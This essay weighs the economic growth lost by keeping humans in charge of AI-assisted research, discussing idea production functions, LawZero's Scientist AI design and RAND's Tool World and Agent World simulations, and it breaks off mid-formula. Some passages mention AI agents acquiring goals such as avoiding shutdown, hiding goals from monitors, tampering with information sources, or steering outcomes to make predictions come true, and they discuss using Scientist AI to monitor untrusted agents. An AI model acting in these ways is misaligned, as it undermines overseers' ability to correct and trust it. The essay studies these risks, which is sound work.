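# What growth is lost by keeping humans in charge of AI-assisted research, and whether competitors would accept the loss

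## What it means to keep humans in charge of research, and how the lost growth is measured

In human-directed research, people choose the questions and decide what happens next, no matter how much of the work artificial intelligence (AI) does. The alternative is to use autonomous AI researchers, which are systems that choose, run and judge research without a person deciding each step. Their owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Several proposals for safer AI would keep research human-directed, out of concern that people could lose control of AI that works on its own, and especially of AI that improves itself.

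A rule that keeps humans in charge of research may slow the progress of science, AI and the wider economy. A company or country that follows the rule while its rivals do not may come under pressure to drop it. How much growth is lost depends on exactly what the rule forbids and on how research turns into growth.

### Three rules that people often confuse

Under an *assist-only rule*, AI raises the output of human researchers but does not work as a researcher on its own. A chemist may ask it to suggest candidate molecules or predict how a reaction will go, but the chemist plans the experiment, runs it and draws the conclusions. AI used this way is called assistive AI. Scientist AI, a proposed design for AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own to act on, comes close to fitting this rule.

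A *direction rule* allows much more. AI may carry out whole projects if people set the questions and approve the next step. A thousand AI agents could run simulations all weekend if a person picked the problem on Friday and decides on Monday what to do with the results. Research is then limited by human attention rather than human labour.

A *self-improvement limit* restricts autonomous AI researchers' work on AI but leaves them free to work on medicine, materials or farming. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to develop better AI systems, which then do the same. In September 2026 a group of civil society organisations asked governments for such a limit "until it can be done safely", in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The same month Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal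 safeguards exist, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The writers of such a rule must distinguish true self-improvement from ordinary AI development, which already relies on AI tools. Jackson discusses this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* for the Institute for Security and Technology.

The losses depend on both the rule and the company. A drug company could lose a great deal under an assist-only rule. Under a self-improvement limit, it would keep its autonomous AI chemists and lose only the better ones that AI-run AI research might have built. For an AI company, the self-improvement limit would restrict its core business.

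### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, as when a house is heated with more gas and less electricity. They are complements when each is useful only with the other, which is why a second engine doesn't help a car that lacks a wheel.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, eight for carrying out the work and two for human decisions about what to try and whether to believe the result. If AI does the eight weeks' work in one, the project takes three weeks. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project takes two weeks, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of five. The work and the decisions are complements, meaning the project needs both, and AI has sped up only the work. If AI could make the decisions as well as people do, it would be a substitute for them, and this limit would disappear. Economists measure how easily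 one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits total output.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models research as many complementary tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The tasks that people still do are "weak links" that limit overall progress. The paper assumes complements partly because the opposite assumption has an implication that is too strong. If machines could easily replace researchers, accumulating more machines would make growth explode even if no further tasks were automated. Later models mostly keep the bottleneck, according to the literature survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which contrasts them with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which partial automation can be enough to cause explosive growth.

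History gives the weak-link view some support. Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that US growth rates have not risen, even though microscopes, computers, DNA sequencers and the internet have automated parts of research for a century or more. He adds that growth might have slowed without them, which nobody can check. This record may also be a poor guide to AI, because none of those tools could choose an experiment, so they had to complement the people who did.

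A direction rule makes human judgement a complement to AI by law, whether or not AI could have supplied that judgement. If AI could have supplied it, the rule creates a bottleneck that technology alone would have removed.

### How research becomes growth

Economists describe the link from research to growth with an idea production function, an equation for how fast new knowledge appears. Its standard form is:

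**new knowledge per year = R × A^(1−β)**

R is research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how much each gets done. A is existing knowledge, which economists usually measure indirectly, by how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The exponent β (beta) is the strength of diminishing returns to research. Diminishing returns mean that each further advance tends to need more research effort than the last.

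Knowledge is central because any number of people can use the same idea at once. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet software only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, R ÷ A^β. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep knowledge growing at the same rate forever. When β is above zero, the growth rate they produce falls as A rises. At β = 3.1, each doubling of knowledge multiplies the research effort needed for the same growth rate by about 8.6 (2 to the power 3.1).

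The β of 3.1 is an estimate for the whole US economy. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with productivity growth since the 1930s. They measured effort as spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth stayed flat or fell. They calculated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. They estimated β at 3.4 in this working paper, and the 3.1 in general use comes from the later version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use its inverse, 0.32.

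β varies widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues found a β of only 0.2 for the density of computer chips, which grew 35% a year over four decades while research effort rose 18-fold. For corn yields they found 4.5 or 7.2, depending on how they measured effort. If research on computing has such weak diminishing returns, extra effort there produces much more progress than in the economy at large, and a self-improvement limit restricts AI research in one of the fields where it would achieve the most. The chip estimate may understate diminishing returns, though, because it counts any gains that came from advances in other industries as the result of chip research.

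Crowding is another uncertainty. Twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as much, because they may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiment. Economists allow for this by raising R to a power λ (lambda) of one or less; the equation above takes λ as one. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that data for the whole economy let us estimate only the ratio of λ to β. If both λ and β are small, the long-run results below still hold, but the economy takes longer to reach them.

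### A better assistant and a workforce that can be built

In the long run growth settles at a steady rate only if R and A^β rise together. Since A^β grows β times as fast as A, the rule is:

**long-run growth = growth of research effort ÷ β**

With effort growing 4% a year and β at 3.1, productivity grows about 1.3% a year, a little under the US economy's average of about 1.5%.

If an AI assistant gives every researcher a one-time 50% increase in output, research effort jumps by half and productivity growth jumps from 1.3% to 1.9% a year. But knowledge then accumulates faster, so further advances get harder sooner. Half of the extra growth is gone after about 13 years, and growth eventually returns to 1.3%. Productivity still ends up about 14% higher than it would have been (1.5^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.14). Jones makes the same point about education. Twenty years of schooling make a researcher more productive,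 but if every generation gets the same twenty years, the quality of researchers does not keep growing.

By contrast, a company can build more AI researchers. If they make up most of the research effort and their number grows 30% a year, the same rule gives long-run growth of 30 ÷ 3.1, or about 9.7% a year. The quality of each AI researcher affects the level of output but not this growth rate.

All three cases in the table start from the same point. In the last case, the growth rate of total research effort switches immediately from 4% to 30%, which is a simplification.

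| Case | Productivity after 10 years (today = 1) | After 20 years | After 30 years | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort grows 4% a year, no AI | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.3% |
| The same, plus an assistant worth 50% | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.62 | 1.3% |
| Effort grows 30% a year through AI researchers | 1.50 | 3.64 | 9.5 | 9.7% |

The 30% figure seems plausible. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years, far faster than 30% a year. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption about AI's capability and efficiency, and chips also have other uses, but no human workforce has ever been able to grow as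 fast as that computing capacity did.

Growth of 30% a year cannot continue forever either, because someone has to pay for the chips and build them. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the equation, the stock of machines grows in line with output, and people still do all work other than research. If β is three times λ, automating research then raises long-run growth only from one third of the population growth rate to one half, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year when the population grows 1% a year. Growth can be very fast for a long time before it slows to that rate, since US spending on information-processing equipment is still below 2% of national output. The 9.7% is best read as the growth rate during such a build-up. It could last if AI also took over the production of chips and other goods, or if diminishing returns were weak enough for growth to become explosive, meaning that its rate keeps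 rising.

The first two rows of the table also rest on generous assumptions. Research effort can keep growing 4% a year only if an ever larger share of the population works in research. Jones expects its growth to slow to the rate of population growth in the long run, so the 1.3% figure without AI may be too high.

The contrast between assistant and workforce also weakens if the assistant keeps getting better. One that added a further 4% to each researcher's output every year would double the growth of effective effort to 8% and lift productivity growth to 2.6%. Aghion and colleagues describe a way this could happen. Each year machines take over a fixed fraction of the tasks that people still do, so even a constant number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If automation stops, the extra growth stops too, leaving only a higher level of productivity. An assist-only rule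 would eventually force automation to stop, because it permanently reserves some tasks for people. How much growth is lost depends on how far automation could have gone before it reached the reserved tasks, and on how long it takes to reach them. That could take decades, in which case the rule would reduce growth little in the meantime.

### Three ways to state the growth penalty

The growth penalty is the difference between the paths that research or output would follow with and without a restriction. One can state it as a lower growth rate, a lower level at a given date, or a delay in reaching a given level.

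The growth lost to an assist-only rule, when the alternative is the 30% workforce, can be measured in three ways. As a *rate*, the long-run loss is 9.7% minus 1.3%, or 8.4 percentage points of growth a year. As a *level*, it is the productivity gap at a chosen date. After 20 years, productivity is 1.40 instead of 3.64, about 61% lower. As a *delay*, it is how much later the restricted economy reaches the same productivity. The unrestricted economy passes 1.40 after nine years, so by year 20 the restricted one is 11 years behind, and the delay keeps growing.

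The choice of measure can change how serious a loss looks. If a country banned even the 50% assistant while it was the best AI available anywhere, the country's long-run growth rate would not change, but its productivity would end up 12% lower than it could have been. At 1.3% growth a year, that would put the country permanently about ten years behind. A rival in a race would probably care most about the delay, whereas a finance ministry would look at the level of productivity.

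Delay is also the natural measure of lost growth under the boldest forecasts. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If unrestricted AI could achieve that, a country that kept its research at the old pace would be about 90 years behind at the end of the decade. They also warn that new technology takes time to spread through an economy, so incomes would at first lag by much less than knowledge.

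All of these figures depend on the baseline, which is what the AI available at the time could do if nobody restricted it. The loss is therefore small while AI is poor at research and grows as AI improves, even if the wording of the rule never changes. Other baselines are misleading. An assist-only rule would seem to sacrifice no growth if compared with research before AI, since assisted researchers outperform unassisted ones, while a comparison with an imagined AI that can do everything would make the loss look ruinous. The figures also leave out any accidents that the rule prevents, which should be counted as a benefit.

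Little or no growth is lost by keeping humans in charge of work that AI could not have taken over anyway. If a clinical trial has to follow its patients for two years, requiring a doctor to approve the design adds perhaps an afternoon. If no AI can yet tell a promising research question from a dull one, requiring people to choose the questions changes nothing, because people would have chosen them anyway.

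## Scientist AI, a design for research without autonomous agents

Scientist AI is the best-developed design for AI that could speed up research without becoming an autonomous researcher. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposes the design. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led that work, now develops it at LawZero, a non-profit he founded.

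Bengio worries that training AI agents by rewarding them for results or having them imitate human writing can give them goals that nobody chose, such as avoiding being switched off. Scientist AI would understand the world as a scientist does but would not pursue any goals in it.

### How the design would work

The 2025 plan has two main parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

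The developers would first sort the training data, a step LawZero calls contextualisation. Most text records what somebody chose to say, which may be false, so they would label it as a claim somebody made. Ptolemy's statement that the Sun goes round the Earth, for example, would be labelled as something Ptolemy wrote. Only measurements, proofs and the output of computer programs would count as direct facts about the world. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claims, while a model trained on labelled data would only learn more about the people who make them.

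The world model then looks for theories of cause and effect that fit the data, and weights each one by Bayes' rule:

**weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true**

The length term favours simple theories. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down starts with a weight 1,024 times lower.

To answer a question, the inference machine takes a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose three theories of a disease have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and they give a drug a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of working. The answer is 70% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1). A system that relied on the most likely theory alone would answer 90%, which is overconfident. Real questions involve far too many theories to list, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates.

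Finally, nothing that happens as a result of an answer may influence training, a property that LawZero calls consequence invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict Brazil's result. He could ensure he was right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. An AI rewarded for how events turned out after its answers could learn to do the same. Scientist AI's training would compare its probabilities only with a fixed set of past data.

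*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version of the design and renames its parts. The Predictor supplies the probabilities. The Explainer suggests intermediate statements for it to evaluate, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. The Scaffold, which is ordinary program code, passes questions to the Predictor and decides whether to release the answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

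### Which parts of agency it removes

Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, all of which come in degrees. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

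Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals. It would also have very few affordances, or ways to act on the world, because it could only report probabilities. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that removing any one of intelligence, goals and affordances would prevent most ways of losing control. Their design restricts both goals and affordances in case one restriction turns out to be incomplete.

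If intelligence can be separated from goals and the ability to act, Scientist AI would understand as much as an autonomous AI researcher, and research would slow down only where people have to set the goals and take the actions.

### Where the research cycle would slow down

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which data lead to theories, theories lead to experiments, and experiments produce more data. With Scientist AI, people choose what to investigate. The world model then produces candidate theories at machine speed, and another network, the experiment generator, proposes experiments that could distinguish between them. People run the experiments in a laboratory or in simulation, and the results go back into the data.

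The generator favours experiments with a high *information gain*, those whose results should remove a lot of uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. If A gives a cell culture a 90% chance of turning blue and B gives it 10%, the expected information gain is about 0.53 bits, a little over half of the one bit needed to identify the right theory. A blue result would raise the probability of A from 50% to 90%. If both theories give an 80% chance of blue, the information gain is zero. The network that estimates these gains can be trained without a laboratory. The system picks an experiment and a theory, then samples a result that would be likely if that theory were true.

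The system can also do most of the work of interpreting a result, because it can recalculate the probabilities at once. But Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, so the next question has to include the earlier results. Changing what the Predictor has learned takes another training run.

How much human approval slows research depends on how long the experiments take. Suppose the system needs an hour to propose theories and an experiment, and a person takes a day to approve it. If the experiment is growing cells for three weeks, approval makes each round about 5% longer. If it is a ten-minute simulation, a round takes about 25 hours with approval and 70 minutes without, so an autonomous system could complete more than 20 rounds in the time one takes with approval. Many experiments in AI research are computer runs, so approval could slow AI research far more than cell biology.

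Laboratory robots would widen the gap in biology too. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes early systems that link AI to automated laboratories. These systems generate hypotheses, run experiments, process the results and start again. Scientist AI would not rule out the robots themselves. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents, such as one that operates drug-discovery equipment, may be safe enough if they can do nothing else.

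### What its designers expect from it

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", including in medicine, but they give no figure. Their best evidence is that AI has already helped science without acting as an agent, most famously by predicting protein structures. That success shows how valuable prediction can be once people have posed a good question and collected suitable data, but it is weaker evidence about fields where finding the question is the hard part.

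They also propose using Scientist AI as a check on AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action breaks a safety rule under any plausible reading of that rule, and block the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to install a software patch. The system would compare the predicted consequences with fixed safety limits before letting the agent install it. In an invited talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio likewise suggested using Scientist AI to monitor untrusted agents.

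This second use would sacrifice much less growth, because research could run at machine speed without waiting for a person. The checks would still use computing power and block some useful actions by mistake. But the agents would be doing the research, which breaks the assist-only rule. Bengio and colleagues say the checker has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so Scientist AI would have to keep up with the best agents in the world. They also say more research is needed on whether such checks would work against an agent that hides its goals.

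### Would an AI that cannot act also learn less?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that it would. Branwen compares "tool AIs", which only provide information, with "agent AIs", which act on their own.

Part of the argument, as described earlier, is that waiting for human decisions limits the total speed-up. Supervision can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the humans originally chose most moves. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

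Branwen's more original claim is that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. For example, finding the lowest toxic dose of a drug among about 1,000 possible doses could take hundreds of random tests. A system that tests the middle dose, rules out half the range and repeats needs about ten. Branwen cites a similar theoretical result, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them.

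The Go program AlphaGo is a more practical example. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the human games did not contain.

An agent can also choose to just answer questions, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train.

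Scientist AI can keep many of these advantages. Many of Branwen's examples are choices within a computation, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a problem, and the design allows those. The experiment generator also chooses what to learn from. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments and use tools. They say the Scaffold or a person can do the acting while the Predictor stays neutral. The Scaffold may search databases or run code, as long as the results reach the Predictor only as information and are never used to train it to influence the world.

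Approving experiments in batches also keeps some of the benefit of choosing them one by one. In the drug example, 31 evenly spaced tests narrow the range to a thirty-second of its size, and another 31 find the dose. The person gives two approvals instead of ten, but the search takes 62 tests instead of ten. This is worthwhile when experiments are cheap and human attention is scarce.

Scientist AI would not learn from the results of its own actions, which is how AlphaGo improved when it played against itself. It could practise on examples from its world model, but the rules of cell biology, unlike those of Go, are not known exactly. The loss is probably greatest for skills that are hard to learn from written records, such as getting a long project past a series of dead ends. Branwen points out that data from experts contain few of the mistakes that experts know to avoid, so a system trained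 only on such data can fail badly in unfamiliar situations.

Scientist AI may also need more computing power. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter suggested that less agentic training would produce less ability for the same amount of computing. Developers who needed a system good enough to cure cancer would then have to use more computing, which might bring back some of the agency they had tried to avoid. The commenter thought it might take experiments to measure this effect.

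### Does a system that designs experiments become an agent?

Another commenter in the same discussion argued that an AI is an agent if people plan to carry out the experiments it suggests or otherwise follow its advice. A defender of the proposal replied that agents are dangerous because of how their answers are selected. An agent's answers are chosen to bring about some result, so they depend on what people will do in response. A truthful predictor gives the same answer whatever people do with it, leaving aside self-fulfilling predictions.

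This is a good reply for single predictions, but it is less convincing for plans. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal may be to put the AI itself to work on it, since the AI is one of the most effective resources available. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. The research cycle has much the same form, except that the system looks for informative experiments instead of ways to reach a goal, and people can refuse to run them. The second difference disappears if people approve every experiment automatically.

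LawZero's descriptions of how Scientist AI handles experiments are hard to reconcile. The 2025 plan includes a generator that looks for informative experiments, but Fornasiere and colleagues write that when two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI averages them and does not seek an experiment to decide between them. Both can be true if the generator is separate from the Predictor. Even then, a preference for informative experiments is a mild form of goal-directedness by LawZero's definition. It seems much less worrying than an ordinary goal, because the generator learns from imagined results and gets no reward for changing anything in the real world. The 2025 plan still identifies a risk that the system might propose tampering with its sources of information, and would exclude such tampering from the experiments the system can consider.

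In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues cover only the Predictor and leave the safety of agents built around it to future work. A Scaffold that ran the whole research cycle could recover most of the time lost to human approval, but LawZero would need a further safety argument for it.

### What LawZero's 2026 results say about performance

The main result in the 2026 paper is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

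**probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R**

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained networks with similar errors, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10^−20,000. However, real mistakes may not be independent. Bengio and colleagues also cannot calculate R or C directly in practice.

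The paper's claims about accuracy matter more for growth. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the best probabilities its data can support, but an autonomous researcher that collected better data could still overtake it. The authors have no finished method for labelling the training data, and they leave tests of their main assumptions to future work.

LawZero's experiments so far have not measured usefulness for science. In one study that LawZero lists among its research, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when and where researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This may help show whether a model can detect that it is being trained. As of the 2025 plan, the theory-generating methods behind Scientist AI had worked only on specialised problems with short theories, and Bengio and colleagues said that nobody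 had yet shown how to scale them up.

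## RAND's comparison of an assistive and an autonomous AI economy

Nobody has measured how much a system like Scientist AI would help researchers, so any estimate of the growth penalty has to start from assumptions. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American policy research organisation RAND, ran one set of assumptions through a growth model in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (2025).

The model compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In *Tool World*, AI only assists people. In *Agent World*, AI agents do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can run as many of them as their computers allow. Sytsma chose the two as extremes and expects reality to fall between them.

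On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. This gap is larger than the growth lost by keeping humans in charge of research, because Tool World excludes agents from offices and factories as well as laboratories.

### Research effort in the two economies

Both economies have the idea production function described earlier, but they differ in what counts as research effort:

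**Tool World: research effort = human researchers × (1 + t)**

**Agent World: research effort = human researchers + w × AI researchers**

Here t is the extra output a researcher gets from an AI assistant, between 0.1 and 0.9. Sytsma based this range on studies in which AI tools raised productivity in various jobs by 14% to 60%, and allowed for better tools. The weight w is the number of human researchers one agent is worth. It runs from 1 to 20 in Sytsma's list of parameters, although the main text gives 1 to 10. The value of 20 assumes an agent that works a little over four times as many hours as a person and gets about four times as much done per hour.

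Suppose each economy has 100 human researchers. With t at 0.5, Tool World has the equivalent of 150 researchers. If Agent World adds 1,000 agents, each equivalent to five researchers, it has the equivalent of 5,100. Agent World can keep adding agents, while Tool World can never exceed 190.

In Sytsma's model, human researchers make up 0.5% of the workforce in 2025, and this share grows by 1.8% a year in both economies. The researchers' AI assistants do not improve during a run, because t stays fixed.

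Tool World therefore represents an assist-only rule with a fairly weak assistant. Neither equation describes a direction rule.

### How computing capital becomes AI workers

The workers in Agent World are agents that run on computing hardware, and their number is proportional to the stock of hardware. Each year the economy spends a fixed share of output on hardware, between 0.3% and 10% depending on the run. The price of hardware falls 15% a year, so by 2045 a dollar buys about 26 times as much as in 2025.

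Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, each unit of hardware also supports more agents as prices fall. Sytsma calls this self-replication and varies its strength. In the strongest version, a unit of hardware runs 26 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025, so a dollar buys about 670 times as many (26 × 26, before rounding). In the weakest version, a unit runs 38% more.

In RAND's model, "self-replication" is just a formula that links the number of agents to the price of hardware. No agent in the model designs a better agent, so the results are a poor guide to how much a limit on self-improvement would reduce growth.

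Some of the hardware assumptions can already be compared with data. Investment in data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to *Economic impact of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. That is well inside Sytsma's range but far below its midpoint of about 5%. The assumed 15% fall in prices is slower than in one estimate Sytsma cites, in which computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, so prices fell about 24% a year. But processors are only part of the cost, and the Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as an increasingly binding constraint as AI models grow.

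The most speculative number is how much computing an agent needs. Sytsma starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A computer of that speed could support about four agents, if each worked the hours of a full-time employee. But the simulations assume that an agent needs between 100 and 100,000 such computers, so even the most efficient agents use about 400 times as much computing as the brain estimate implies. If agents became as efficient as brains, Agent World would have far more of them, and the gap would be much wider.

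### Results of the 1,000 simulations

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing a different combination of the uncertain parameters. Both economies start from the same output, capital, population and productivity. A version without AI provides a baseline.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
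| Mean size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The mean gap in growth between Agent World and Tool World is 3.8 percentage points, and the median gap is 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's.

The average of 3.6 overstates the difference in a typical run. An economy that grows at 5.8% instead of 2.0% for 20 years ends up about 2.1 times as large, and at the median rate of 4.6% it would be about 1.7 times as large. The average is higher because Agent World ends up hundreds or thousands of times larger in a few runs. One run in which it finished 1,000 times larger would add about 1 to the average of 1,000 runs.

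In most runs, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to produce much more than the assistive economy. In this model, an assist-only rule would therefore reduce output only slightly before the mid-2030s, and a government that reviewed the rule every few years could see little loss for a long time.

Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected more modest growth. Their median forecast for US growth up to 2050 was 3.5% a year if AI progressed rapidly, and 2.5% a year without assuming any particular pace of AI progress. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability. They were forecasting the real economy, including the delays and politics that Sytsma deliberately left out.

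Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. This happens when agents are few and not very productive, but also because the equations give human researchers in Agent World no AI assistants. With 100 people and 20 agents worth one person each, Agent World has a research effort of 120, while assistants could raise Tool World's to 150. Scientists in a real economy with agents would presumably use assistants too, and Agent World would then hardly ever grow more slowly than Tool World.

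To see which assumptions mattered most, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth gap from the parameters, then shuffled the values of one parameter at a time and checked how much worse the predictions became. The most important parameter was the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run, which nobody knows to within a factor of 1,000. The share of output spent on hardware and the productivity of AI researchers also mattered a lot.

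The mean gap depends even on how that number is drawn from its range, which spans three factors of ten. Drawing uniformly on an ordinary scale puts about 90% of the draws in the most efficient factor of ten, while drawing uniformly on a logarithmic scale puts only a third there and would make the mean gap smaller.

### The jump when agents dominate research

Sytsma also compared runs by the share of researchers who are agents. Agents add little to growth when their share is below 25%. When it is above 90%, Agent World's lead is very large by 2045, but Sytsma's figures for it vary from more than 15 percentage points a year in the introduction to 25 or more in the summary and more than 30 in the results.

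The proposed explanation is that diminishing returns make productivity growth dip in these runs until about 2040, when there are enough agents to overcome them. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

Much of the jump comes from measuring agents as a share of all researchers, so it is weaker evidence than it appears against a compromise that keeps people heavily involved in research. There is one agent per human researcher at 50%, nine at 90% and 999 at 99.9%. The top group therefore ranges from nine agents per person to thousands, and its average is bound to be far above the others even if each extra agent adds the same amount of research.

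Another problem with the comparison is that the runs with the most AI researchers also have the most agents in ordinary work, because those runs combine cheap agents with heavy spending on hardware. Some of their growth would therefore have occurred even if every researcher had been human.

### How much safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also uses the simulations to roughly compare lost growth with safety. A hypothetical planner chooses between the two worlds without knowing which of the 1,000 runs will come true. The planner values each world at its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed output the planner would consider as good as the gamble. Sytsma then calculates how much Tool World's output would have to rise for the planner to value the two worlds equally.

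A planner who doesn't mind risk much would need a 23% increase, and a very cautious one would need 10%. Cautious planners need less because they give little weight to the few spectacular runs that produce much of Agent World's advantage. Twenty years of output, discounted at 8% a year, add up to about 12 times the output of 2025, so the required increases are worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times that year's output. If safety and other benefits outside the model are worth more than that, Tool World is the better choice up to 2045.

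These thresholds are low for an economy that ends up 3.6 times larger, mainly because most of the gain arrives late, and at a discount rate of 8% a dollar in 2045 is worth only 21 cents today. A lower discount rate or a longer horizon would raise the thresholds. When Sytsma lets the growth gap continue beyond 2045, they rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output.

Under the formula for the least cautious planner, the threshold is equivalent to a chance of about 10% that Agent World would destroy all output at the start, which is enough to cancel its advantage. The calculation counts only output lost up to 2045 and puts no value on lives. Sytsma considers this threshold low because preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth an unlimited amount, and notes that Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about explosive growth and extreme risks.

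In a separate calculation, the median gain from self-replication beginning one year earlier is about 60% of 2025 output, or 5% for each month. The estimates run from 20% at the 5th percentile to 380% at the 95th. Sytsma infers that safety measures delaying takeoff by more than about 24 months would lose more than the lower threshold of 1.2 times output.

The 60% overstates the value of earlier AI because the calculation moves the whole economy forward by a year. It includes growth from ordinary investment, population and human research as well as growth from agents. The same method gives a value of about 18% of 2025 output for an economy that has no AI and grows 1.8% a year, so close to a third of the median figure would appear even if AI contributed nothing.

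### Separating research from ordinary work

A rule that kept humans in charge of research could still let agents drive lorries, write software and handle insurance claims. Sytsma's model doesn't include such an economy. Tool World has no autonomous agents, while Agent World has them in both research and other work, so the 3.8-point difference between the two doesn't measure the growth lost under a rule for research alone. That loss would be smaller, because agents in other work would still add output.

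How much growth is lost depends on where the agents work. Suppose there are as many agents as human workers, each agent does the work of one person, and the same share of agents as of people work in research. Labour in ordinary production doubles, which in Sytsma's production function raises output by 57% even without any more buildings or machines. Research effort also doubles, but productivity was growing by only 0.9% a year, so after ten years the extra research has raised output by about 6%. In this example, an economy that banned AI researchers would still get nearly all the gain.

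If all those agents went into research instead, research effort would rise about 200-fold, because only one worker in 200 is a researcher, and research would supply the whole gain. Sytsma gives no rule for dividing agents between the two activities, although the growth lost by keeping humans in charge of research depends heavily on that division.

Other work suggests that ordinary production could account for a large part of the gap. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines take over all production tasks within 20 years while technology stays the same. It eventually grows 18% a year without any research, compared with about 2% in their business-as-usual case. Once machines can do all the work, output grows as fast as people accumulate machines, and the number of workers no longer limits growth. The 18% follows from their assumption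 that a machine produces half its own value each year, and growth would be slower if machines produced less.

Korinek and Suh also consider the automation of research, as a separate extension. There, growth becomes explosive once

**automated share of research tasks > unautomated share of production tasks × β**

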